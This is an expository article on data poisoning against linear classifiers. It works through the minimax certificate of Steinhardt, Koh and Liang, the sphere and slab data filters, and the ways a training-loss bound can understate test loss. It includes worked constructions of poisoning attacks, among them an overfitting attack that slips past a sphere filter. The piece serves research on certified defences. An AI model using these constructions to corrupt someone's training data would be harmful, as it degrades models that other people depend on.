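# Training loss as a stand-in for test loss in data poisoning analysis: the assumptions and how they fail

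## Data poisoning and the attacker's two-level problem

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. Many systems learn from data that strangers supply. Spam filters learn from incoming mail, sentiment classifiers from product reviews, and malware detectors from samples collected by public repositories. Anyone who can contribute data can add bad examples, and the trained model may then make more mistakes on everyone's data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that opening a user account can be all the access an attacker needs.

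The damage from such an attack is how badly the model does on new data, which is awkward to analyse. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang therefore use the model's performance on its training data instead. This substitution is safe under some conditions and badly wrong under others. The motivation for it comes from the attacker's original problem.

### Loss and error

Each training example consists of a list of features x (such as the pixel values of an image or the word counts of an e-mail) and a label y, which is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ, one per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get a score θ·x, and predicts the sign of the score. Training searches for a θ whose predictions agree with the labels.

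The natural yardstick is the 0–1 error, the proportion of examples that the classifier gets wrong. It is a poor guide for the search, though, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every prediction as it was and the count does not move. Training procedures minimise a smoother penalty instead. For the support vector machine (SVM), the classifier in most of the work on this subject, the penalty is the hinge loss:

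ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y(θ·x))

The product y(θ·x) is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0. A margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6 even though the prediction is right, and a margin of −0.5 gives a loss of 1.5.

The average hinge loss is never smaller than the 0–1 error. A wrong prediction has a margin of zero or less, so its hinge loss is at least 1, while a right prediction adds nothing to the error and has a hinge loss of at least 0. An average hinge loss of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of the predictions are wrong. A low error does not guarantee a low hinge loss, because a single example with a margin of −9 adds 10 to the total loss but counts as only one mistake. The hinge loss is also convex in θ, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also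 a global minimum.

Training loss is the average loss on the examples the model trained on. Test loss is the average loss on the data it will face afterwards. Steinhardt and his co-authors define test loss as an expected value over the distribution that produced the clean training data, whereas *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) measures performance on a fixed, finite test set. Training picks the weights to suit the training examples, so training loss tends to be lower than test loss. A model with many weights and few examples can fit accidents of its sample. The usual remedy is regularisation, which limits the size of the weights θ. It can impose a hard cap ρ on the norm of θ or add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss.

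### The game

Steinhardt and colleagues model data poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game starts with n clean examples drawn from the true distribution. The attacker sees these examples and adds εn of their own. The defender then trains a model on the combined set. The attacker wants the model's test loss to be high, and the defender wants it to be low.

The poisoned fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. On MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, the attacker can add 390 images at ε = 0.03 and 3,902 at ε = 0.3. Those 3,902 images make up 23% of the combined set.

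The attacker may add examples but not change or delete existing ones. This matches how most systems take in data. Reviews, insurance claims and user feedback arrive all the time, but an attacker would have to break into the system to alter a stored record.

The assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are more contentious. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker knows all the clean training data and the defender's algorithm, and Koh and colleagues add the test set, which the defender never sees. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, concede that knowledge of the training data is generally unrealistic, though an attacker could collect a substitute set from the same distribution. The assumption has nevertheless remained in use, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) goes further by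 assuming the attacker knows the model's parameter values at each training iteration.

The case for assuming that the attacker has full knowledge comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A determined attacker can often reconstruct the details anyway. The argument is strong for an upper bound on damage, since a limit that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less. It is weaker for demonstrations of attacks, because an attack that succeeds with full knowledge may be much less effective when the attacker has only a rough idea of the data.

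### Filtering the training data

If a defender trains on all the data they receive, even one poisoned example can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. The defences in this literature therefore begin with sanitisation, in which the defender removes examples that look anomalous and trains on the rest. The feasible set F contains every point (features and label together) that would pass this filter and that follows the basic rules of the input format, such as pixel values between 0 and 1 or whole-number word counts.

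Two simple filters recur throughout. Both start from the class centroids, the average feature lists of the positive and the negative examples. Write μ for the centroid of the class that a point's label names, and μ′ for the centroid of the other class. The sphere defence (Koh and colleagues call it the L2 defence) keeps a point if it lies close enough to its own centroid:

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

The slab defence looks only at the direction that separates the classes. It projects the point onto the line through the two centroids and keeps it if it is not too far from its own centroid along that line:

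|(x − μ)·(μ − μ′)| ≤ s

A two-dimensional example shows why a defender would use both the sphere and slab tests. Let the positive centroid be (2, 0) and the negative one (−2, 0), with r = 3 and s = 8. The centroids are 4 apart, so s = 8 allows a deviation of 2 along the line between them. A positive point at (2, 5) passes the slab test because it does not deviate along that line, but the sphere test rejects it because it is 5 away from its centroid. A positive point at (−0.5, 0) is 2.5 away from its centroid, so it passes the sphere test, but the slab test rejects it because it lies along the line and past the midpoint, more than 2 from its centroid.

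The defender chooses how strict to be, and a stricter filter removes more honest data along with the suspicious. Steinhardt and colleagues set thresholds that remove about 30% of the clean data in some of their illustrations, while Koh and colleagues remove 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues also test filters that remove points with a high loss under a preliminary model, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data. All of these filters are automatic, so a poisoned e-mail may be feasible even if its words make no sense to a human reader.

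The source of the centroids also matters. An oracle defence uses the true centroids of the underlying distribution. No real defender has these, but the oracle is a useful benchmark because a dataset that an attacker can damage even under this defence is hard to defend. A data-dependent defence estimates the centroids from the combined data, including the poisoned points, so the attacker can try to move the centroids, and the feasible set with them, and then exploit the shift.

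### Which mistakes the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the average error on the normal data distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack, since it makes the model worse for everyone. A targeted attack aims at chosen test examples or a chosen group. Koh and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from one web domain as real news, which might hardly change average accuracy. Backdoor attacks, which plant a specific misbehaviour in the model, are also targeted, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes them as preserving normal performance on clean data.

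Formally, indiscriminate and targeted attacks differ only in the data on which the attacker measures success. In an indiscriminate attack, this data comes from the same distribution as the clean training set, so the clean examples provide information about the attacker's objective. They may provide very little information about the objective of a targeted attack.

### A maximisation with a minimisation inside it

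Write C for the clean examples and P for the poisoned ones. The attacker's problem is then:

choose P, with εn points, to maximise the test loss of θ̂,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises the training loss on (C ∪ P) ∩ F.

This is a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the poisoned points at the outer level, the defender trains the model at the inner level, and the attacker must choose with the defender's response in mind. The inner level is manageable on its own, since the hinge loss is convex and training an SVM is routine. The full problem is harder because the poisoned points affect the test loss only through the trained parameters θ̂. To find out what moving a poisoned point does, the attacker has to retrain the model or estimate the result of retraining. On MNIST-1-7 with ε = 0.03, the attacker has to design 390 images of 784 pixels each, or 305,760 numbers.

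The dependence can be erratic even in a toy case. Take a classifier with a single feature and a single weight θ, no regularisation, and ten clean examples: five at x = 1 with a positive label and five at x = −1 with a negative one. New data look exactly the same. Every clean example has margin θ, so the test loss is max(0, 1 − θ), and the defender reaches zero loss by setting θ = 1. Now the attacker adds one point (ε = 0.1) at some positive position t, with a negative label. The defender minimises

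10 · max(0, 1 − θ) + max(0, 1 + tθ).

As long as t is below 10, the ten clean examples outweigh the poisoned one, the minimum stays at θ = 1, and the test loss is zero. Once t passes 10, the minimum jumps to θ = −1/t. Every prediction on new data is then wrong, and the test loss rises abruptly to about 1.1. It then declines slowly, to 1.05 at t = 20 and 1.01 at t = 100.

An attacker who starts at t = 5 and makes small adjustments cannot tell which way to move, because the test loss is flat there. The outcome also depends on how strict the sanitisation is. An oracle sphere defence with radius 6 around the negative centroid at −1 confines the attacker to t ≤ 5, which makes the attack useless. With radius 12, the attacker can reach t = 11 and ruin the model.

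Real problems have many such plateaus and ridges, and attackers have mostly relied on local search. Biggio and colleagues moved a poisoned point uphill on the hinge loss of a validation set, recomputing the SVM after each step. In their example runs, one poisoned point among 100 training images raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. But the method finds only a local maximum, so it can't show whether a more damaging attack exists. The bilevel problem is also computationally demanding, which has made heuristic attacks appealing, according to *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025).

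A good local maximum may be enough for an attacker, but a defender needs an upper bound on the harm that any attack of a given size can do, and no list of failed attacks can establish one. Proving such a bound is still much harder than finding a strong attack. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study a close relative of the SVM on eight small and medium-sized datasets, without any sanitisation. Local search took less than a second on average on seven of the eight, and the attacks it found reduced accuracy by up to 29 percentage points across the eight datasets. They then gave a global solver an hour per run to find the best possible attack and prove it optimal. None of the 128 runs succeeded. On their smallest dataset, with about 64 training examples and three poisoned points, the tightest bound still allowed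 for an attack 9% stronger than the best one found.

Their attacker maximises the loss on the clean training examples and does not use unseen test data. The problem is still hard because the defender minimises a different quantity, the loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. As long as the two objectives differ, the attacker has to account for how the defender's retraining responds to each change in the poisoned examples. To avoid this, the analysis needs a single objective that the attacker maximises and the defender minimises.

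## Replacing test loss with training loss, step by step

The combined training loss, which the defender already minimises, can serve as that single objective. It is the total loss on the clean and poisoned examples divided by n, the number of clean ones. Steinhardt and colleagues connect it to the attacker's real goal, the test loss, in three steps. Two are approximations and one is an inequality that always holds.

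Write R(θ) for the clean training loss and J(θ, P) for the combined training loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) · (sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over the clean points C)

J(θ, P) = R(θ) + (1/n) · (sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over the poisoned points P)

### From test loss to combined training loss

Step (i) swaps the test loss for the clean training loss:

test loss of θ ≈ R(θ)

The average loss on the clean examples is an approximation of the test loss. These examples are a random sample from the distribution that defines the test loss, so for a model fixed in advance, the two losses will be close if the sample is large. But the defender's model depends on the clean examples themselves, and on poisoned points that the attacker chose after studying them. The approximation therefore has to hold for every model the attacker could produce. Steinhardt and colleagues justify it with a concentration theorem, which requires enough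 clean examples and a cap on the size of the weights. Koh and colleagues repeat both conditions and state explicitly that the test data must come from the same distribution as the clean training data.

Step (ii) adds the losses on the poisoned points:

R(θ) ≤ J(θ, P)

For every model, dataset and attack, the combined training loss is at least as large as the clean training loss, because the hinge loss is never negative and so adding the poisoned losses cannot reduce the sum. Suppose there are 1,000 clean points with an average loss of 0.10 and 30 poisoned points with an average loss of 2.0. The clean losses add up to 100 and the poisoned losses to 60. Dividing by the number of clean points gives a clean training loss of 0.10 and a combined training loss of 0.16. The difference of 0.06 is the poisoned fraction times the average poisoned loss, 0.03 × 2.0. The two training losses would be equal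 if the model fitted the poisoned points with zero loss.

Step (iii) replaces the defender's model θ̂ with θ̃, the model that the defender would obtain by keeping every clean point and filtering only the poisoned ones. This is necessary because J includes clean points that the filter removed, so θ̂ does not quite minimise J. Steinhardt and colleagues expect the replacement to matter little as long as the filter does not remove important clean data.

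The replacement in step (iii) can lower the bound but cannot raise it, because θ̃ minimises J and so its combined training loss is at most that of θ̂. The lowered value may no longer be a valid upper bound. Koh and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that it favours the defender, because a clever attacker might place points so that the filter removes especially useful clean examples.

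Put together, the steps read:

max over P of the test loss of θ̂

≈ max over P of R(θ̂)  (step i, an approximation)

≤ max over P of J(θ̂, P ∩ F)  (step ii, always valid)

≈ max over P of J(θ̃, P ∩ F)  (step iii, an approximation)

= max over P ⊆ F of min over θ of J(θ, P)

The last line follows from the definition of θ̃ and the fact that the attacker gains nothing by adding points the filter will remove. Steinhardt and colleagues call the result the minimax loss, M. If both approximations are good, no attack with εn points can push the test loss much above M. The test error can't go much above M either, because the average hinge loss is never smaller than the error.

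### The same chain in two notations

Koh and colleagues restate the chain with different conventions, which produce an extra factor of 1 + ε and an extra penalty term.

| | Steinhardt and colleagues | Koh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of L(θ; S) | Sum of the losses over S | Average of the losses over S, plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² |
| Limit on the weights | Hard cap ρ on the norm | Penalty of strength λ |
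| Combined training loss J | L(θ; C ∪ P) / n | (1 + ε) · L(θ; C ∪ P), less the penalty |
| Test loss | Expected loss over the distribution | Average loss on a finite test set |

The factor of 1 + ε appears because J divides the total loss by n, while an average over the combined set divides it by (1 + ε)n. In the example above, the average over all 1,030 points is 160/1,030, or about 0.155, and multiplying it by 1.03 gives J = 0.16.

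The defender minimises the loss plus the penalty, so an attacker who shares this objective must maximise the sum as well. With λ = 0.01 and weights of norm 2, the penalty is 0.02. Multiplying it by 1.03 gives 0.0206, which raises the bound from 0.16 to about 0.181. The upper bound is still valid because the penalty is never negative, but it is looser. The attacker can now also increase the objective by making the weights larger, which by itself does no damage.

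### What the shared objective makes easier

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, use the chain rule to break down the attacker's original two-level problem. The effect on the test loss of moving a poisoned point is the product of two factors: how the test loss changes with the weights, and how the trained weights change with the poisoned point. The second factor takes more computation because it depends on the outcome of retraining.

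With a shared objective, the hard-to-compute factor drops out. The defender has already minimised J over θ, so a small change in the weights leaves J unchanged to first order, which holds exactly for smooth losses. An attacker who wants to know whether a small move of a poisoned point raises the minimum of J can therefore hold the weights fixed and look only at that point's loss. Lu and colleagues call this the zero-sum reduction, because any gain for one player on the shared objective is an equal loss for the other.

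Computing M directly still means choosing all εn points together and anticipating the model that the defender will train on them. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by swapping the order of the two operations:

M ≤ min over θ of max over P ⊆ F of J(θ, P)

The inequality holds because, for any attack P₀ and any model θ₀, the smallest value of J(θ, P₀) over all models is at most J(θ₀, P₀), which is at most the largest value of J(θ₀, P) over all attacks. It therefore still holds when P₀ is the attack that maximizes the left side and θ₀ is the model that minimizes the right side. In the game, the player who moves second can respond to the other player, and the swap gives the attacker this advantage.

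Once the model is fixed, the poisoned points stop interacting. Each one adds its own loss, divided by n, and the attacker can do no better than to find the feasible point with the highest loss and use it εn times. The inner maximum therefore has a simple form:

U(θ) = R(θ) + ε · (highest value of ℓ(θ; x, y) over F)

On MNIST-1-7, the attacker now chooses only the 784 pixels of one image and its label, instead of 305,760 numbers. Every θ gives a valid upper bound U(θ) on M, although most of these bounds are loose. At θ = 0, for instance, every example has a hinge loss of 1, so U(0) = 1 + ε. Lowering U(θ) tightens the bound.

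The one-weight classifier from the previous section, with ε = 0.1, shows how the bound behaves. Neither approximation introduces any error there, since new data look exactly like the clean data and the sphere defence keeps every clean point. With a radius of 6, the worst feasible point for a positive θ is a negative example at 5 (or its mirror image), which has a loss of 1 + 5θ. Then

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + 0.1 · (1 + 5θ),

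which is smallest at θ = 1, with a value of 0.6. The true worst-case test loss at this radius is still zero, and the whole 0.6 is loss on the poisoned point. With a radius of 12, the worst point moves out to 11 and U(θ) is smallest at θ = 0, with a value of 1.1, which is about the test loss that an attacker can really cause there. So the same calculation gives a very loose bound with one filter and a tight bound with the other.

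### Algorithm 1

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U(θ) with a procedure that also builds an attack along the way. It starts at θ = 0 and repeats the following εn times:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current θ, and add it to the attack.
2. Calculate U(θ), and keep the value if it is the lowest so far.
3. Move θ in the direction that reduces R(θ) plus ε times the loss on the new point.

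The output is the lowest value found, U*, together with the εn points. The third step must also keep the weights within the cap ρ. The algorithm keeps a running total z of the downhill directions so far and sets θ = z/κ. The divisor κ starts at 1/η, where η is the step size, and increases whenever θ would otherwise exceed the cap.

Finding the worst point is easy for a linear classifier, because the hinge loss is highest where the margin y(θ·x) is lowest. Under the sphere defence, the worst point lies a full radius from the class centroid, in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with the positive centroid at (2, 0), r = 3 and θ = (0.5, 0), the worst positive point is (−1, 0), which has a margin of −0.5 and a loss of 1.5. The slab defence, which allows a deviation of 2, excludes this point. The worst remaining positive point is (0, 0), with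 a loss of 1. At ε = 0.03, the slab reduces the contribution of positive poison to U(θ) from 0.045 to 0.03. When both defences apply in many dimensions, a standard quadratic programming solver finds the worst point for each label, and the algorithm uses the one with the higher loss.

For a point with a margin below 1, the hinge loss falls fastest in the direction yx, so step 3 moves the weights towards giving the newest poisoned point the attacker's label. The next search therefore looks for the worst point under a model that has begun to fit the earlier poisoned points. Koh and colleagues use the same loop with an ordinary gradient step and the penalty in place of the cap. They also begin with a burn-in period, during which the model updates but the attacker records no points, to keep points chosen against the untrained starting model out of the attack.

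### How close the attack comes to the bound

The points that Algorithm 1 collects are one particular attack, so training on them gives a combined training loss of at most M, while U* is at least M. Proposition 1 of Steinhardt and colleagues limits the distance between the two:

J(θ̃, P) ≤ M ≤ U*, and U* − J(θ̃, P) ≤ Regret(εn) / (εn)

Regret comes from online learning, where in each round t a learner must pick a model θₜ before seeing that round's loss function fₜ. The regret after T rounds is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight.

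In Algorithm 1, fₜ(θ) is R(θ) plus ε times the loss of θ on the t-th poisoned point. That point was the worst one for θₜ, so fₜ(θₜ) = U(θₜ), and the learner's average loss is the average of the U(θₜ) values. For a fixed model θ, the average of fₜ(θ) over all εn rounds is R(θ) plus 1/n times the sum of the losses of θ on the poisoned points. This total is J(θ, P), so the best single model in hindsight is θ̃, the model the defender would train on the finished attack. The average regret is therefore the average of the U(θₜ) values minus J(θ̃, P). Since U* is no larger than the average of the U(θₜ) values, the proposition follows.

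The guarantee is useful if the average regret is small. Steinhardt and colleagues state a regret bound for their algorithm under which the average falls at least as fast as 1/√(εn), given a suitable step size. If G is the largest gradient norm along the way, their formula gives a gap of at most ρG/√(εn), so quadrupling the number of poisoned points halves the bound. On MNIST-1-7, the bound is about ρG/20 for 390 poisoned images and ρG/62 for 3,902.

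The argument relies on convexity in two places. First, U(θ) is convex because it combines averages and maxima of convex functions, which allows a simple algorithm to achieve low regret. Second, the defender's training must reach the global minimum, or the trained model is not θ̃ and its loss may exceed M. With a non-convex loss, an attacker could try to trap training in a bad local minimum, so Steinhardt and colleagues say that their upper bound would no longer be valid, though the procedure might still produce useful attacks. Swapping the min and max does not require convexity, and the feasible set need not be convex either. It can, for example, be restricted to whole-number word counts.

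The proposition requires the feasible set to stay fixed. Under a data-dependent defence, the poisoned points also change the feasible set, so placing them all at one point may no longer be the best attack. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore maximise over distributions of poisoned points. Replacing test loss with training loss still gives an upper bound on M, but a mixture of two feasible attacks may be infeasible, so the attack is no longer guaranteed to come close to the bound.

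Even when J(θ̃, P) and U* meet, both are training losses. If the attack achieves a combined training loss of 0.160 and U* is 0.161, then M is known to within 0.001. The test loss of the poisoned model could still be 0.10 or 0.35, because no test data entered the calculation. A small gap between attack and bound is evidence that the optimisation worked, but not that steps (i) and (iii) are accurate.

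### Four terms that make up the test loss

An exact formula separates what M captures from what it leaves out. For any model θ and any set of poisoned points that passed the filter:

test loss = shift term + generalisation gap + combined training loss − ε × average poisoned loss

The shift term is the test loss minus the expected loss on the distribution that produced the clean training data. It is zero when the test loss is an expected value over that distribution. If the test loss is an average over a finite test set, the term also includes sampling error. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on the training distribution minus the clean training loss. The last two terms together equal the clean training loss, as in the first example, where 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

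The approximate certificate uses only the third term. It drops the first two on the assumption that they are close to zero, and it drops the fourth because doing so is always safe. The discarded fourth term also provides a cushion, since the test loss stays below the combined training loss as long as

shift term + generalisation gap ≤ ε × average poisoned loss.

In the example, the cushion is 0.06. A generalisation gap of 0.03 with no shift would give a test loss of 0.13, so the bound of 0.16 would still hold even though step (i) was off by 0.03. A gap of 0.05 and a shift term of 0.20 would give a test loss of 0.35, more than twice the bound. If the model fits the poisoned points perfectly, the cushion is zero, and any positive error in the first two terms raises the test loss above the combined training loss.

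No separate term accounts for the filtering of clean data. Filtering affects the combined training loss, which may be higher for the real model θ̂ than for the idealised θ̃, and so may exceed M.

### Failed certificates and weakened attacks

Replacing test loss with training loss gives the defender a bound and the attacker an attack, and either can fail without the other. The defender's certificate fails if some allowed attack causes a test loss above the computed bound. The attack is weaker than it could be if maximising the combined training loss leads the attacker to pass over poisoned points that would have raised the test loss more.

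Consider three hypothetical attacks, each with 30 poisoned points against 1,000 clean ones and no distribution shift:

| | Clean training loss | Average poisoned loss | Combined training loss | Generalisation gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Attack B | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.149 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Attack C | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

If only A and B are possible, a min-max attacker chooses A because its combined training loss is higher, even though B would do more damage. The certificate of 0.16 is still correct for both, so a valid bound can come with a poor attack. Koh and colleagues noted that the original min-max attack risks this when ε is small. It may select points that the defender's model will not fit, raising the combined training loss while barely raising the loss on the clean data. Such points are also easy to catch with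 a filter that removes high-loss examples. Koh and colleagues therefore allow only poisoned points that have a low loss under decoy parameters, which come from a model chosen in advance for its high test loss and low clean training loss.

Attack C, an overfitting attack, raises the test loss to 0.31 while leaving the clean training loss low, so the certificate of 0.16 fails. The min-max attacker would also miss the most harmful option, because it would rank C last of the three. Lu and colleagues warn more generally that the shared training objective may not reflect an attack's true influence on test data.

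A weakened attack is much easier to detect than a failed certificate. Anyone with held-out data can train a model on the poisoned set and measure its test loss. A certificate, however, is a claim about every attack of a given size, and testing it against the attacks that Algorithm 1 produces proves little. Those attacks maximise the combined training loss, so they have no particular tendency to enlarge the two terms that the certificate ignores.

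Later papers on certified defences describe the guarantee differently. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes it as an upper bound on the effectiveness of any attack and says it applies only to linear models. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, distinguish it from their own certificates, which give the number of training examples an attacker must add or remove before the prediction for one specific input can change. The 2017 certificate covers only average accuracy and assumes that the training and test data come from similar distributions. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) mentions the same assumption and calls the result a high-probability lower bound on test accuracy. That description is correct only if one adds an allowance for the generalisation gap, and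 the U* from Algorithm 1 does not include one.

Steinhardt and colleagues present the bound as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage. Computing it requires clean data separated from any poison, which defenders do not have if their training set may already be poisoned.

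## How large the training set must be

The accuracy of step (i) depends on n, the number of clean examples. For a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the inaccuracy is ordinary sampling error. With 1,000 clean examples, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sample averages) gives at least a 95% chance that the model's error on new data is at most 3.9 percentage points above its error on the sample.

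A poisoning attacker, however, can search for a model that does well on the clean examples only by chance. If a million classifiers each have an error of 10% on new data and their mistakes are independent, a typical one gets about 100 of the 1,000 clean examples wrong, but the best gets only about 58 wrong. An attacker who can steer the defender to that classifier produces a training error below 6%, while the true error is 10%.

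Uniform convergence is a guarantee that covers every such model at once. For a finite list of K models, dividing the permitted failure probability by K is enough to get this guarantee, and the margin grows slowly with K. With a million models, Hoeffding's margin widens from 3.9 to 9.2 percentage points. But this method doesn't work for a linear classifier, which has infinitely many possible weight vectors.

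### A bound for every model at once

Rademacher complexity is the usual substitute for counting. To compute it, we give each clean example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, and find the model whose scores correlate best with those signs. The complexity is the average of that best correlation. A class of models that can match any pattern of signs can also fit chance patterns in a sample.

For linear classifiers with a cap ρ on the norm of θ, the calculation is short. Let R be the length of the longest example the distribution can produce (a different quantity from the clean training loss R(θ)). The best correlation with a given set of signs is

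max over ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ(θ·xᵢ) = (ρ/n) · ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖

The cross terms in the squared length of Σ σᵢxᵢ average to zero, which leaves the sum of the squared lengths of the examples, at most nR². The complexity is therefore at most ρR/√n. The number of features does not appear in this bound. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the same bound for examples of length at most 1, and *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* (Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, 2009) proves a more general version that covers other norms. If the defender instead caps the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the bound depends on the number of features d, but only through √(log d).

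They then combine the complexity with a theorem by Bartlett and Mendelson, which turns it into a bound on the generalisation gap. For the hinge loss, which changes by at most one unit per unit of score, the result is the one that Steinhardt and colleagues quote in their appendix. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ with norm at most ρ satisfies

generalisation gap ≤ ρR · (√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))

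Here log is the natural logarithm, and δ is the chance that an unlucky draw of the clean examples breaks the guarantee.

The only randomness is in the draw of the clean sample. Unless that draw is unlucky, the inequality holds for every allowed θ, however the defender arrived at it. The attacker may know every clean example, place poisoned points anywhere and use any ε, because the theorem does not involve poisoned points. The inequality also covers the model θ̂ that the defender trains after filtering, as long as the defender fixed ρ before seeing the data. Adding the right-hand side to the clean training loss turns step (i) from an approximation into an inequality.

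Steinhardt and colleagues write the bound with an absolute value, which would limit the difference in both directions, but the corollary in Kakade and colleagues is one-sided. It states that expected loss is at most the average loss on the sample plus the allowance. A certificate needs this direction, since the danger is a test loss far above the training loss. The reverse inequality matters to an attacker who wants to be sure that a high clean training loss will carry over to new data. It has the same proof, and claiming both inequalities at once with 95% confidence makes the allowance about 4% larger.

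One constant in the formula is slightly too small for the hinge loss. Bartlett and Mendelson's theorem requires an upper bound on the loss, and the corollary uses ρR, but a clean example misclassified with a score of magnitude ρR has a hinge loss of 1 + ρR. At ρR = 10, correcting this makes the second term 10% larger. The figures below use the published formula.

### The allowance in numbers

At δ = 0.05, the bracket equals 3.224/√n. Besides MNIST-1-7, the experiments in this literature use Dogfish (images of dogs and fish, represented by neural network features), Enron (spam and non-spam e-mails) and IMDB (film reviews).

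| Dataset | Clean examples n | Allowance per unit of ρR | Allowance at ρR = 10 | Largest ρR with an allowance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 1.77 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.076 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Enron | 4,137 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 2.45 |

The product ρR is the largest score that an allowed model can give to a clean example. At ρR = 10, an allowance below 0.05 requires about 416,000 clean examples, or about 448,000 with the corrected constant. This number grows with the square of ρR and the inverse square of the allowance, so halving the allowance to 0.025 would raise the first figure to about 1.66 million.

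Reducing ρR lowers the required number of examples, but when ρR is below 1, no example can reach a margin of 1, so every example has a hinge loss of at least 1 − ρR. On Dogfish, the theorem gives an allowance of 0.05 only when ρR is at most 0.66, and then every permitted model has a clean training loss of at least 0.34. Even at ρR = 1, the smallest value at which any example can have zero loss, an allowance of 0.05 requires about 4,160 examples, slightly more than Enron has.

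These constants are loose because the theorem covers every distribution whose examples have norm at most R and every weight vector under the cap, including many that no attacker could bring about. At ρR = 10, the allowance for Dogfish is 0.76 while the certified loss is below 0.1, so the theorem can't turn the approximate certificate into a useful guarantee. This doesn't show that an attack can open a gap of 0.76. Steinhardt and colleagues say that a suitable ρ, relative to R and n, rules out overfitting attacks, which is right as a statement about what happens as n grows. For a fixed ρR, four times as many clean examples halve the allowance, and adding features doesn't increase it. At the sizes in the table, however, step (i) depends on the data being more favorable than the worst case.

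### An overfitting attack, step by step

When there are more features than clean examples, the test loss can change while the clean training loss stays the same. The n clean examples span at most n dimensions of the d-dimensional feature space, so at least d − n independent directions are orthogonal to all of them. Adding a multiple of such a direction to θ does not change the clean examples' scores, and therefore does not change the clean training loss. New examples usually have a component along the direction, so the test loss can change.

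Dogfish has 1,800 clean training examples and 2,048 features, so at least 248 independent directions in feature space are orthogonal to every clean example. IMDB has 25,000 examples and 89,527 features, which leaves at least 64,527 such directions. Koh and colleagues note that the similar numbers of examples and features on Dogfish may allow attackers to exploit overfitting. MNIST-1-7 has far more images than pixels, so its size doesn't guarantee any such direction. The number of these directions doesn't measure the danger by itself, because some are harmless. For example, a pixel that is black in every training image supplies one, but a weight on it does no harm because new images are black there too.

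A made-up dataset the same size as Dogfish shows how an attacker could use one of these directions. The first feature equals the label, and the other 2,047 are noise, each set at random to +0.5 or −0.5 in every example. A model with weight 1 on the first feature and 0 on the rest gives every clean training example and every new one a margin of 1 and a loss of zero.

The attacker reads the 1,800 clean examples and computes a unit vector v, within the 2,047 noise features, that is orthogonal to every example. Such a vector exists because there are more noise features than examples. The attacker then copies a positive clean example, moves the copy 0.25 along v, and labels it negative. A model that fits both must give the original a score of at least 1 and the copy a score of at most −1. The score must therefore fall by at least 2 over a distance of 0.25, so the weight along v must be −8 or lower.

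One model that fits all 1,801 points has weight 1 on the first feature and −8 along v. Its training loss is zero on both the clean and the poisoned points. But new examples have random components along v with a standard deviation of 0.5, which shift their scores by random amounts with a standard deviation of 4. The test loss is about 1.6, and the model gets 40% of new examples wrong.

The attack depends on the attacker seeing the sample before choosing v. If the attacker had chosen v beforehand, the clean examples would have had random components along v, just as new examples do, and a weight of −8 would have raised the clean training loss to about 1.6 as well.

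A sphere defence barely helps, because honest examples lie 22.6 from their class centroid and the copy lies 22.7 from the negative one. A radius of 23 would keep them all. With a single poisoned point, ε is 1/1,800. The worst feasible point for the original model has a loss of 23, so U(θ) is 23/1,800. The approximate certificate would therefore bound the test loss at about 0.013, while the defender's actual test loss could be 1.6. A slab defence could catch this particular copy, because it lies at the positive centroid when projected onto the line between the classes.

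A norm cap limits the harm by limiting how much weight the model can put in the unseen direction. With ρ = 2, a model that keeps weight 1 on the first feature can put at most √3, about 1.73, along v. The test loss is then about 0.35 and the error 12%. This loss is well within the theorem's allowance, which is about 3.4 at n = 1,800 (R is 22.6, so ρR is about 45). But 0.35 is far above 0.013, so a cap of 2 is too loose for the approximation to hold at this sample size.

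### Stability when the attacker sees the whole sample

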